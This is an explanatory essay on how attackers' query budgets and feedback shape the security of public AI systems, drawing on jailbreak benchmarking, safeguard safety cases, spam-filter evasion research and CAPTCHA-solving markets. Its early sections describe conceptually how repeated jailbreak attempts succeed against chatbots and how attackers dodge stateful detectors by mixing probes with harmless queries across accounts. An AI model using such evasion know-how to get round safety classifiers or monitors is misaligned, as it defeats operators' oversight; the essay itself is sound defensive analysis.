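# How Attackers' Query Budgets and System Feedback Shape the Security of Publicly Exposed AI Systems

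## What an attacker gains from repeated tries

Many AI systems are open to the public. A spam filter checks mail from any sender, a CAPTCHA (the puzzle a website uses to tell people from programs) tests every visitor, and a chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT answers anyone who opens an account. Anyone who can use such a system can also probe it by entering something, seeing the result, and trying again with a changed input. The system's security depends on how many times an attacker can try and how much they learn from each attempt.

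Login pages faced the problem of repeated tries long before chatbots did. NIST, the US standards institute, requires in its digital identity guidelines that login systems limit failed attempts. It also asks for a list of banned passwords, long enough to cover what an attacker would probably guess before reaching the limit, and adds that a much longer list brings little extra security. The limit on attempts therefore determines how strong passwords have to be. Designers of AI systems can't make the same calculation because, unlike possible passwords, the inputs that will fool a language model can't be counted. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) points out that the learning algorithms in wide use lack the formal security proofs that exist for parts of cryptography.

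### The probing loop

A query is one input together with the response it returns, even if that response is a refusal. An attacker with black-box access can send queries and read the responses but cannot see the system's internals, such as its code, its training data or the numerical weights that training produced. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only "system interfaces readily available for normal use". An operator cannot simply block this exchange, because attackers use the same interfaces as customers, the first query of an attack may look exactly like a customer's question, and a system that returned nothing would be useless.

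Feedback is whatever an attacker can learn from a response about how close an attempt came to success. For systems that sort inputs into classes, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish a bare label, a label with confidence scores for the few likeliest classes, and a full set of scores. They also grade the number of queries an attacker can make. Someone trying to get a malicious program past the scanner on one computer may get a single try, while someone who has downloaded a model can query it without limit. Most attackers on a hosted service fall in between. Their query budget is the number of queries they can make before they run out of money, time, accounts or patience.

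Feedback can greatly reduce the number of tries an attacker needs. If a combination lock has 10,000 possible codes and shows only whether a guess is right or wrong, a guesser needs about 5,000 tries on average and 10,000 at worst. If the lock also shows whether the true code is higher or lower than the guess, the guesser can halve the remaining range each time by guessing its middle, and will open the lock in at most 14 tries. Security engineers call a system an oracle if its answers, even a bare yes or no, let an outsider learn something its owner meant to hide. A chatbot's refusals can also serve as an oracle, but how much they reveal has to be measured.

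The halving works only if the guesser picks each code after seeing the last result. Someone who writes down fourteen codes beforehand and tries them in order has 14 chances in 10,000, whatever the lights show. That is a static attack, a set of attempts that the attacker prepares in advance and does not change in response to the target. An adaptive attacker changes the next attempt based on earlier responses or knowledge of the defense. This definition combines two usages that are often confused. Duddu and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers use "adaptive" for an attacker who knows about the defense, whereas security researchers assume that knowledge and reserve the word for attackers who learn from responses. A defense tested only against static attacks has not been tested against either kind of adaptive attacker.

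Attackers who target language models often want a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in third-party material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user.

### The arithmetic of independent tries

Researchers who test for such failures often report the attack success rate at k, the share of targets on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. In a jailbreak test, each target might be one forbidden request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that the rate counts requests, not individual responses. A model that refuses a request 99 times and complies on the hundredth try has therefore failed on that request at k = 100.

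To see how the rate might grow with k, suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability p and that no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two in a row fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker gets at least one success unless all k attempts fail, so the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 1%, a hundred attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success. This is lower than the 100% given by multiplying 1% by 100 because some attackers succeed two or three times in a hundred tries and others never do. The first success takes 1/p tries on average, which here is 100. The table gives the chance of at least one success for harder systems and other budgets.

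| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Making a system ten times harder to fool protects it almost exactly as much as cutting every attacker's tries to a tenth. If a system fails once in a thousand tries, a tester who tries ten times has a 99% chance of seeing no failure and may call the system safe, but an attacker with a thousand tries will probably get through.

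The formula assumes that tries are independent, which has to be tested on real data. Nguyen and colleagues caution that it may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty. An adaptive attacker's later tries should be better than the early ones, in which case the formula understates the risk. Unequal difficulty makes it overstate the risk. If half of all targets give way on 2% of tries and the other half never do, the average is still 1% per try. But after 100 tries the attacker will have succeeded on about 43% of targets, not the 63% the formula predicts, and no number of tries can raise that above 50%. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) makes the general point that replacing varying chances with their average overstates what repetition achieves. It also distinguishes a true ceiling like this one from a tiny chance of success, which protects a target only until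 someone can make enough tries.

For repeated tries to help an attacker, something must also vary between them. If a program always returns the same output for the same input, a hundred identical attempts achieve no more than one. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. As the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) explains in its *Technical Blog*, the same instruction can therefore produce different results from one try to the next, and an attacker who can repeat it cheaply is more likely to succeed eventually.

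### What a try costs

The formula takes k as given. In practice k depends on what attempts cost, and they can cost four things:

- money, for fees, computing power or hired help;
- time and skill, to write an attempt, read the response and think of something better;
- accounts, if the operator bans those that misbehave;
- the risk of exposure, which may identify the attacker or show the operator a method that took weeks to find.

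Whichever of these runs out first sets the query budget.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could measure several of these obstacles by the time they take to overcome. The developer pays testers to get past the safeguards and plots the harmful requests that each tester gets answered against the hours spent. Testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and the developer adds the time needed to get a new account to their hours. A separate team estimates that time by looking for ways around the identity checks. The developer then compares the result with the attackers' "willingness to pay", meaning how long they would keep trying before giving up. On this view, a beatable safeguard can still be good enough if beating it takes longer than the attacker is willing to spend. The conclusion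 therefore depends heavily on the estimate of how long attackers will persist, and the scheme's inputs come partly from surveys of experts. The scheme also concerns novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so it provides little assurance against a patient, well-funded attacker.

An attacker's chance of being detected grows with repeated attempts, just as the chance of success does. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives each attempt some probability d of detection, so an attacker stays unseen through k attempts with probability (1 − d)^k. At d = 1%, an attacker who needs 100 attempts stays unseen only 37% of the time. Suppose also that detection ends the campaign and that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independent of detection. The attacker then succeeds unseen about half the time at d = 1%, but only about one time in twelve at d = 10%. In the second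 case, a bigger query budget does not help, because detection nearly always comes first. If the attacker can start again on a new account with nothing lost, about twelve accounts would be enough on average, and the price of an account matters as much as the quality of the detector.

### What a defender can change

Defenders can limit tries, reveal less, detect suspicious patterns of queries, and raise the price of access. Vassilev and colleagues list measures of all four kinds for language models. The guide *Input threats*, from the software-security foundation OWASP, groups its controls in much the same way.

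The simplest measure is a rate limit, a cap on the queries that one account, address or customer can send in a given period. It limits k directly, but a cap of 100 queries a day still allows 36,500 a year, so it mostly just delays a patient attacker. Another measure, response obfuscation, is to hide, coarsen, randomize or falsify responses so that an attacker learns less from them. For example, an operator might return a label but withhold the confidence score. The attacker still has as many tries, but the early ones are less help in improving the later ones.

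Detection can work on single queries or on sequences. A safety classifier is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful, and it may look at each query alone. Stateful detection compares a query with earlier ones to spot probing. Fourteen guesses at the combination lock that keep halving the range look suspicious, even though no single guess does. To evade stateful detection, attackers mix their probes with harmless queries and spread them over several accounts, so that the detector has only fragments to compare. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) includes this tactic in its threat model. Either kind of detector can produce a flag, which is a record that a safeguard judged a query suspicious, whether or not the operator tells the user.

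Flags can lead to bans, which, like fees and identity checks, make access more expensive. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues also buys up jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice could afford.

OWASP warns that its controls on access and output may not help if the attacker can use the same model, or a similar one, elsewhere. An attacker who can practice on a downloaded copy may need very few queries to the real target.

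All four levers also affect honest users. Vassilev and colleagues concede that capping queries and returning less detail may interfere with good uses. A researcher with a large batch of documents can hit the rate limit, and a customer with good reasons for privacy may object to an identity check. Detectors also produce false positives, which are harmless requests that get blocked or flagged, and these add up because there is far more honest traffic than hostile traffic. Suppose a service receives a million harmless queries and a thousand hostile ones each day. A detector that catches every hostile query and misjudges only one harmless query in a thousand will raise 2,000 flags a day, half of them on harmless queries. An operator who bans users on the first flag could lose up to a thousand honest customers a day.

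Attackers can sometimes exploit a limit on failed tries. In 2020 a user of ARIN, the registry that assigns internet addresses in North America, objected to its practice of locking an account after five failed logins, because an attacker could use the rule to shut out the rightful owner. The user wanted a limit nearer to the 100 failures in NIST's guidance, perhaps with a CAPTCHA or a growing delay between tries. A login page can allow that many because a hundred guesses pose little threat to a good password. But against an AI system that fails once in a hundred tries, a hundred tries are more likely than not to produce at least one success.

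### One success or thousands

The same query limit can merely inconvenience one attacker but almost stop another, depending on how many useful responses each needs. Duddu and colleagues contrast a searcher, who wants a single input that the system gets wrong, with a copier, who wants to train an imitation of the model on its answers (usually called model extraction). The copier can use every response, whereas the searcher usually discards the rest once one attempt has worked, though Duddu and colleagues point out that the searcher could sell them.

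A cap of 100 queries per account per day limits a copier much more than a searcher. A searcher whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding within a day on one account. A copier who needs a million answers would take more than 27 years on one account, or would need 1,000 accounts to finish in ten days, so the cap mainly forces the copier to obtain more accounts. Better safeguards mainly hinder the searcher. If the operator lowers the chance per try to 0.01%, the searcher's daily chance drops to 1%, but the copier may be unaffected, since every one of the million queries could be an ordinary question that the system ought to answer. Stateful detection has far more evidence to analyze in the copier's traffic, while a lucky searcher may finish before any pattern forms.

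An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests, can reuse it thousands of times. Most of the time and effort goes into finding it. After that, each use may take a single query, so a cap on tries does little until the operator discovers the method and blocks it.

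## Spam filters and the senders who test against them

Much like someone with a universal jailbreak, a spammer who finds a wording that gets past a filter can send it to millions of addresses until someone retrains the filter. Email spam also provided the first long public record of attackers adapting to a filter that learns from examples. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) recount in *Adversarial Classification* that statistical filters worked well at first, but spammers then started adding harmless words and breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation. Engineers changed the filters to catch those tricks, and spammers found new ones.

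### How a filter scores a message

The standard filter of that period, called naive Bayes, uses mail that people have already sorted to estimate how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. For a new message, it starts with the overall odds that mail is spam and multiplies them by each word's ratio of frequency in spam to frequency in legitimate mail. A word ten times as common in spam multiplies the odds by ten, and a word ten times as common in legitimate mail divides them by ten. The filter is "naive" because it treats every word as independent evidence, although some words nearly always appear together.

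The filter blocks a message if the final odds of spam exceed a threshold, which depends on how bad it is to lose a legitimate message. In the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, a correct decision earns one point, delivering a spam message loses one, and blocking a legitimate message loses 10, 100 or 1,000. At the lowest penalty, blocking has the higher expected score when the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. The threshold rises to 50.5 to 1 at the middle penalty and about 500 to 1 at the highest.

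The caution that protects honest senders also makes a filter easier for spammers to evade. Suppose that half of all mail is spam and that a message contains two words, each ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. The odds that the message is spam are 100 to 1, so a filter with the middle penalty blocks it. Adding one word that is ten times as common in legitimate mail lowers the odds to 10 to 1, and the filter lets the message through.

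A sender who cannot see these ratios can still open a mailbox with the same provider, send mail to it and see which messages get through the filter. Spammers have sometimes got this feedback from other people's mailboxes too. 150sec, a technology news site, describes how they put a tiny image in each message, which the recipient's mail program fetched from the spammer's server when the recipient opened it. With that signal, fewer than thirty added words were enough to get past one person's filter, whereas without it spammers often needed hundreds and might still fail. A mail program that does not load remote images removes the signal, but it also shows legitimate newsletters without their pictures. No such setting can stop senders from using test mailboxes, because a provider has to show its customers their mail.

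### A game with costs on both sides

Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game in which the filter's owner and the sender each weigh gains against costs. The owner gains or loses by each decision and may also have to pay to measure a feature of the message, though for email this costs almost nothing. The sender gains when spam reaches an inbox but loses some value with each change to the text, because an altered advertisement sells less well. A rational sender therefore alters a message only if the least costly change that gets it past the filter costs less than a delivered message is worth.

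The experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. A simulated sender earned 20 points for each spam message delivered and lost one point for each word added, so it could add up to 20 words to a message without a net loss. In a second version, the deduction for each word depended on its length, and in a third, the sender could only replace words with synonyms.

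The researchers then built a filter that accounts for such changes. When a message looks innocent, this filter works out which spam messages the sender could have turned into it with little effort, and how common those would be. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed at the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail.

| Sender's tactic | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects changes |
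|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words at a fixed price | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Swapping in synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter caught four in five spam messages, but none once they contained twenty added words. The second filter recovered all of the lost detection against added words and most of it against synonyms. It also wrongly blocked at most one legitimate message, compared with two for the ordinary filter.

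The experiment gave both sides far more information than they would have in practice. The sender knew every ratio in the filter, while the filter was built with the sender's penalty for each change, which the sender did not expect. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, with senders adding words to their spam, the filter's results swung between two levels and never settled. Words that looked innocent in one round appeared in so much spam that they became suspicious in the next. Senders then dropped them, which made them look innocent again. The filter still did better in every round than an ordinary filter.

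### How many answers a sender needs

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the sender knows the filter. Their sender starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can submit others and learn only whether each gets through. Some ideal message would sell best, and a cost a(x) measures how far any other message x falls short of it. If c(x) = 1 means that the filter blocks x and c(x) = 0 that it lets x through, the least the sender has to give up is

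minimal adversarial cost = the smallest a(x) among all x with c(x) = 0

Lowd and Meek asked whether a sender can find a message at or near this minimum with a polynomial number of queries. The number may grow as some fixed power of the number of features, but not exponentially.

A linear filter adds up a weight for each feature of a message and compares the total with a threshold. Naive Bayes is a linear filter once logarithms turn its multiplication into addition. If the features can vary continuously, a sender can use test messages to find each weight by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie, and so get as close as desired to the smallest change that evades the filter. Halving does not work on a word, which is either present or absent. Even so, Lowd and Meek prove that the sender can evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided that all changes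 count equally.

This is surprising, because they also prove that determining whether a given word can ever affect such a filter's decision is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. A sender can evade a filter with few queries without understanding how it works. Some hypothetical filters do resist evasion. If a filter passed only two messages and the sender knew the less useful one, finding the other would take a lucky guess or an enormous search, but such a filter would be useless for mail.

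To measure how many queries a sender would need, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labeled by hand. They ran a simulated sender against each filter 1,000 times with each of three word lists.

| Words available to the sender | Filter | Median queries | Most queries | Median words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
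| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 261,000 | 6,472,000 | 23 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 119,000 | 646,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 25,000 | 656,000 | 34 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 10,000 | 95,000 | 12 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 755,000 | 31 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 9,000 | 78,000 | 12 |

A sender willing to accept a slightly worse message could therefore use a tenth of the queries. More than half the time, the message found had a cost no more than 17% above the minimum. These figures slightly overstate the attacker's success because they leave out the runs in which the sender never got started, 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. But Lowd and Meek chose a search that was easy to analyze, and they expect that someone who knew about email would need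 far fewer queries.

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) cites a retail price for sending spam of just under $80 per million messages. At that price, 261,000 queries cost about $21, and the longest run in the table costs about $520. Money was no obstacle, but time might have been. If a test mailbox could take 1,000 trial messages a day without attracting attention, 261,000 queries would take 261 days, and by then the provider would have changed the filter. Lowd and Meek asked, "Will the knowledge to defeat a classifier today be of any use tomorrow?" but left the question open.

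### Attack, detection, defense and mutation

*Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes the software that Facebook was using by March 2011 to check 25 billion user actions a day for spam, phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords) and other abuse. The paper divides the contest between attackers and defenders into a cycle of four phases. In the attack phase, spam gets through unnoticed. In the detection phase, the defenders have noticed it but are still preparing a response. In the defense phase, the response is working and the attacker hasn't yet realized. In the mutation phase, the attacker has realized and is looking for a way around it. The defenders want the first two phases to be short and the last two to be long.

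Stein and colleagues put speed ahead of accuracy to detect attacks sooner. They would rather have a filter with 2% false positives today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than one with 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. In one phishing attack they chart, the attacker used each batch of stolen accounts to steal more, and the volume of messages kept growing until the system detected the attack in the eighth hour. In slides for a keynote talk, Stein (2011) also lists the importance of speed as one way this work differs from ordinary machine learning.

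Facebook lengthened the defense phase by hiding its responses. A suspected phisher could still see the messages that the account had sent, but the intended victims could not. This is a strong form of response obfuscation, because the attacker keeps working and learns nothing. Stein and colleagues also describe subverting attackers' "canaries", the probes that warn them when a defense has started working. A sender with a test account, like the one in Lowd and Meek's experiment, would notice that messages weren't arriving unless Facebook recognized that account too. Honest users can also be harmed, since a user wrongly suspected of phishing may keep writing to friends who never receive the messages, and see no error notice to complain about. Stein and colleagues give no figures for how much longer attackers took to notice, so the case for concealment here rests on the engineers' experience.

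Attackers take longer to adapt when a filter relies on features that are hard to change. Early phishers on Facebook used predictable subject lines, and when filters caught those, they added punctuation, formatting codes and images, all of which were easy to add. Facebook then turned to users' spam reports and the network addresses the messages came from, so the phishers had to obtain proxies and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). That attack ended, but similar ones continued. Attackers also ran fake accounts in parallel to get around the limits on each account.

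Fast retraining has lasted because it makes attackers repeat their search, although defenders have to keep putting in work too. A sender who needs 25,000 queries to find a good wording can use it for a year's mail if the filter stays the same, but only for a week's if the filter changes weekly.

### What a million messages earn

How much a spammer can spend searching for messages that pass a filter depends on how much money each delivered message brings in. Kanich and colleagues measured this by infiltrating Storm, a large botnet. They ran eight of the machines that relayed orders to the computers sending the spam. They changed the links in some of the messages, which Storm would have sent anyway, to point to harmless copies of the spammers' websites, where they could count the visitors.

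Over 26 days, intercepted orders to send spam for an online pharmacy covered 347.6 million messages. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them. The site had 10,522 visits from real users, and 28 people tried to buy something, for a total of $2,731.88. That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages. If each message is treated as an independent try, the chance of success per try (p) was tiny, and the business depended on making hundreds of millions of tries (k).

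Filters accounted for much of this. The researchers also had Storm send the messages to their own test accounts. About one pharmacy message in 14,600 reached the inbox at Gmail and one in 58,000 at Yahoo, while Hotmail let none through. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department, on slightly permissive settings, passed about one in 760. Kanich and colleagues warn against ranking the services on one short campaign. Storm's operators kept sending even though these filters stopped nearly every message.

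The spammers' costs must have been very low. The campaign brought in $7.86 per million messages, a tenth of the retail price of sending them, and the sender probably had to share that with the pharmacy. Kanich and colleagues infer that Storm's operators were selling the drugs themselves and paid for little beyond the upkeep of the botnet. They estimate they saw about 1.5% of Storm, which would put the whole campaign at around $7,000 a day in revenue. This is a rough guess, as they acknowledge, because it rests on only 28 sales, and chance alone could have made that 20 or 38. But if the margin was that thin, even a small new cost might have ended the business.

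### Charging computation for each message

One way to impose such a burden is to make the sender's computer solve a puzzle for every message. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed this in 1992, using a puzzle that takes real work to solve but almost none to check. The method is known as proof of work. Someone who writes thirty emails a day would hardly notice a few seconds of computing for each. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be.

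They first imagined a spammer whose computers each cost about $1 a day to run. If the spammer charges 0.005 cents per message, each computer has to send 20,000 messages a day to break even, and a puzzle that takes 4.3 seconds per message would keep it from sending more. But if spam became scarce, its price could return to an earlier high of 0.1 cents. To keep spamming unprofitable even then, the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds, which limits each computer to 2,000 messages a day.

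They then supposed that spammers steal their computing power instead. If spammers control a million hijacked machines and the goal is to cut spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail, each machine must send no more than 250 messages a day. To enforce that limit, the puzzle must take 346 seconds to solve.

Laurie and Clayton estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists. The limit of 250 is only about four times that. The limit of 2,000 leaves ordinary senders about eight times the average, because spammers would buy machines that solve puzzles up to four times as fast as other people's. Many honest senders are well above average. Of some 50,000 customers in one day's logs from a British internet provider, 1.56% had sent more than four times the average and 0.62% more than eight times. If messages were counted by the hour, the limits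 would have caught 13% and 5% of customers, because an honest user switches on the computer and sends a batch, while a hijacked machine can solve puzzles all night. Some of the heavy senders ran mailing lists and might have been exempt.

The later figures from Storm weaken one half of this argument. Laurie and Clayton relied on newspaper reports that about 0.003% of spam messages lead to a sale, which is about 370 times the rate Kanich and colleagues measured. At Storm's earnings, a one-second puzzle would have made a computer costing $1 a day unprofitable. However, Kanich and colleagues caution strongly against applying their rate to other campaigns. The other half of the argument, about stolen machines, depends on how many machines spammers control, not on the price of spam. With 100,000 machines instead of a million, the limit could have been 2,500 messages a day, which few honest users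 would have reached.

CircleID, a site about how the internet is run, reports that Dwork herself came to agree that hijacked machines had made the scheme unusable. Proof of work requires the same amount of computation from everyone, but attackers can steal the computing power from the people the scheme is meant to protect.

### Reputation and identity

Receiving servers judge a message partly by sender reputation, the record of the machine or domain that sent it, so established senders get mail through much more easily than unknown ones. According to CircleID, most computers on the internet send no mail, and when one of them starts, the chance that it is sending spam is over 95%. Distrust of new senders is therefore usually justified, though it hurts small firms that have just set up their own mail servers.

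Kanich and colleagues looked up the Storm botnet's machines on a widely used blacklist of several million addresses. At most of the domains they examined, a machine delivered a smaller share of its spam after it appeared on the list. They could not tell how much of this drop was due to blacklisting and how much to other effects of sustained spamming, such as filters learning to recognize the content. More than three-quarters of the machines that never appeared on the list had never reported a successful delivery, so the list missed few effective spammers. Rewording a message does not get an address off the blacklist, but a botnet has many other addresses to send from. Many small domains also seemed to have no effective filtering.

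Reputation works only if the server knows who the sender is, and email originally let anyone write any return address. Authentication lets the receiving server check that the domain named in a message authorized it. A spammer can pass this check with a domain bought that morning, but a new domain has no record, and a good record takes time to build and is easy to lose. Reputation and authentication probably outlasted the puzzles because a hijacked home computer can solve puzzles as well as any other computer but has no history of sending wanted mail.

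### The banks behind the spam

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked beyond delivery for the part of the business that spammers would find hardest to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web links from spam, visited the sites and sorted those selling drugs, fake luxury goods and software by the affiliate program behind them. An affiliate program runs the shop, takes the payments and arranges shipping, while independent spammers bring in customers, typically for a 30–50% commission. The researchers tried to place 120 orders, of which 76 received payment authorization, and traced where the money went.

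Spammers could easily replace web addresses and servers. More than 80 registrars, the companies that sell domain names, each served a single affiliate program, and hundreds of networks hosted the programs' websites. Payments were far more concentrated. Only 13 banks handled the 76 authorized orders, and a handful of them served the programs behind 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the three categories. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) puts that handful at three, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis, and notes that spammers rarely switched banks.

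Losing a bank could hurt the programs because they kept little of their revenue. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, put costs at about 84% of revenue and profit at 16.3%, so a rise in costs of about a fifth would have wiped out the profit. Discover's *How to stop spammers* reports the researchers' suggestion that Visa and Mastercard refuse to settle payments to known spammers' accounts, as they already did for some online gambling. Unlike a puzzle or a stricter filter, this would not burden people who send honest email. However, a merchant whom the card companies wrongly listed could lose their livelihood, and Discover also raises the question of civil liberties.

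The purchases show where the money went in 2010, when sellers were under little pressure to move it. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that any pressure from the card companies was too weak to stop the trade, so the fact that spammers rarely changed banks is only modest evidence that they couldn't. Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much spam does not directly sell anything. Storm's record supports the second point. Two other campaigns that Kanich and colleagues tracked involved no payment that a bank could refuse. They tried to get people to run a program that would add their computers to the botnet. One recipient in about 265,000 did so in the first campaign and one in 178,000 in the second, far higher rates than for drug purchases.

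## CAPTCHAs and the price of a solved puzzle

A spammer without a botnet can send mail from free webmail accounts. Opening one account by hand takes little effort, and a program can fill in the same form thousands of times. A CAPTCHA limits these signups by requiring human attention for each attempt, much as proof of work would have limited email by requiring computing time for each message.

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, illustrate the need for one with a 1999 poll on the website Slashdot about the best graduate school in computer science. Slashdot recorded voters' network addresses to prevent repeat voting, but students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote one for theirs. MIT finished with 21,156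 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school got fewer than 1,000. Other programs were signing up for thousands of free email accounts every minute.

### A test built on an unsolved problem

von Ahn and colleagues define a CAPTCHA with three numbers. At least a share α of people must be able to pass the test with a probability above β. And any program that passes with a probability above η must be usable to solve a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. In 2003, reading distorted words was such a problem. Cryptographers reason in the same way when they show that breaking a cipher would require factoring a huge number. But nobody can prove that a program will never do what a human brain does, and the paper concedes that many AI researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually. It calls the arrangement a "win-win situation" because either the test keeps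 programs out or somebody has made progress on a useful problem in AI.

The "Public" in CAPTCHA means that an attacker may know exactly how the test works, apart from the random choices behind each puzzle, so the defense does not depend on keeping the method secret. Attackers also get little feedback, because every puzzle is new and failing one reveals almost nothing about the answer to the next.

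A test can work even if some people fail it and some programs pass. Suppose people pass 90% of the time and the best program 10%. If the site requires two passes in a row, the program's chance falls to 1%, but a person's falls to 81%. If it requires two passes out of three, people get through 97.2% of the time and the program 2.8%. With enough rounds, a site can separate the two almost completely, as long as people do better than programs in a single round. But each round takes more of an honest visitor's time, and extra rounds mainly keep out people once programs do better than they do.

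### Paying people to solve the puzzles

Breaking CAPTCHAs could advance AI only if attackers used programs to do it, and many hired people instead. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied this trade in *Re: CAPTCHAs* as both customers and workers. They bought solutions from eight services over about five months, sending a puzzle to all of them every five minutes. The puzzles came from 25 popular websites and one large CAPTCHA supplier. They also signed up as workers at two job sites that supplied such services, where they recorded more than 53,000 puzzles in 82 days. They didn't want to help anyone break into a website, so they paid the same service to have its regular workers solve each puzzle. They also interviewed the owner of one service.

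Retail prices for solving CAPTCHAs ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand. At seven of the eight services, 86–89% of the answers were right. Half of all answers came back within 14 seconds and three-quarters within 20, which is fast enough for most websites. The accuracy figures are approximate because the researchers had no answer key and counted the most common answer as correct. When they checked 1,025 puzzles by hand, this method was wrong for about 8% of them.

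Late or wrong answers raise the effective price. If a service charges $2 per thousand answers and only 70% are both correct and on time, a thousand useful answers cost $2.86. Customers in a hurry could therefore get better value from a more expensive service.

The supply of labor was large. One service solved up to 41 puzzles a second with no sign of overload, which implies at least 400 to 500 people at work, and Motoyama and colleagues estimated the whole industry's capacity at around a million puzzles a day. Advertised wages fell from as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to $1.50 in mid-2008 and often $0.75 by 2010. To find out where the workers lived, the researchers used puzzles to ask them the current time, and 78% of the usable answers matched China's time zone.

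Software was a poor substitute for human workers in those years. If a program cost $10,000 to write, it would have to solve 20 million puzzles before it became cheaper than workers at $0.50 per thousand. A website could detect the program from a sudden rise in wrong answers and change its puzzles long before then. The service owner had tried automated solving and called it "a big waste of time". With CAPTCHAs, the defender invents new designs and the attacker has the harder job of recognizing them, the reverse of spam filtering. Human workers coped better with new designs. Five weeks after one website introduced a puzzle that required telling cats from dogs, a service was selling solutions at twice its normal price, though fewer than half were correct.

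Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA is an economic obstacle rather than a technical one. It costs the attacker a small amount per attempt and stops only those whose profit per attempt would be smaller than that. They applied this to spam, using the earnings Kanich and colleagues had measured for the Storm botnet, roughly $0.00001 per message. At $1 per thousand puzzles, a spammer recovers the cost of a new webmail account after about 100 messages and loses money if the provider closes it sooner. The puzzle prices are reliable because the researchers paid them, but they note that Storm did not send its mail through webmail accounts.

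Motoyama and colleagues still thought CAPTCHAs worth having as a first check, because they let a site save more burdensome checks for suspicious cases. Google, for example, had begun to require confirmation by text message when several sign-ups came from the same address. They heard that Google accounts, which had sold for about $8 per thousand on the underground market, then became hard to buy at any price. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the second check added far more to the attacker's costs than the puzzle had.

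### How programs caught up

Programs improved until the puzzles alone no longer separated them from people. In *The End is Nigh*, Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues (2014) tested one program on eight versions of the distorted-text puzzles used by large websites. Without being adjusted for each version, it solved between 5% and 55% of the puzzles, depending on the version. Researchers at the time considered a design insecure if a program could solve 1%, because an attacker can keep trying after failures. Limiting failures helps a great deal when the success rate is low. If a website blocks an address after five wrong answers, a program with a 5% success rate has a 23% chance of getting in before it is blocked, while one with a 55% success rate has a 98% chance. Bursztein and colleagues suggested that text puzzles might be nearing their end, though they added that reproducing their program still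 cost more than hiring people to solve the puzzles.

By 2023, published attacks had matched or beaten people on most kinds of CAPTCHA. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka et al., 2023) compared 1,400 paid participants, who solved 14,000 puzzles in total, with the best programs in the research literature.

| Type of puzzle | People: seconds | People: correct | Programs: seconds | Programs: correct |
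|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| "I'm not a robot" checkbox | 3–5 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Choosing images (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| Choosing images (hCaptcha) | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Moving a slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

The comparison somewhat favors the programs. Their results come from separate papers, one from 2013, and the programs and people did not solve the same puzzles. For distorted text, human answers counted as correct only when participants agreed with each other, including on capitalization. Ignoring capitalization raises the human range to 73–93%.

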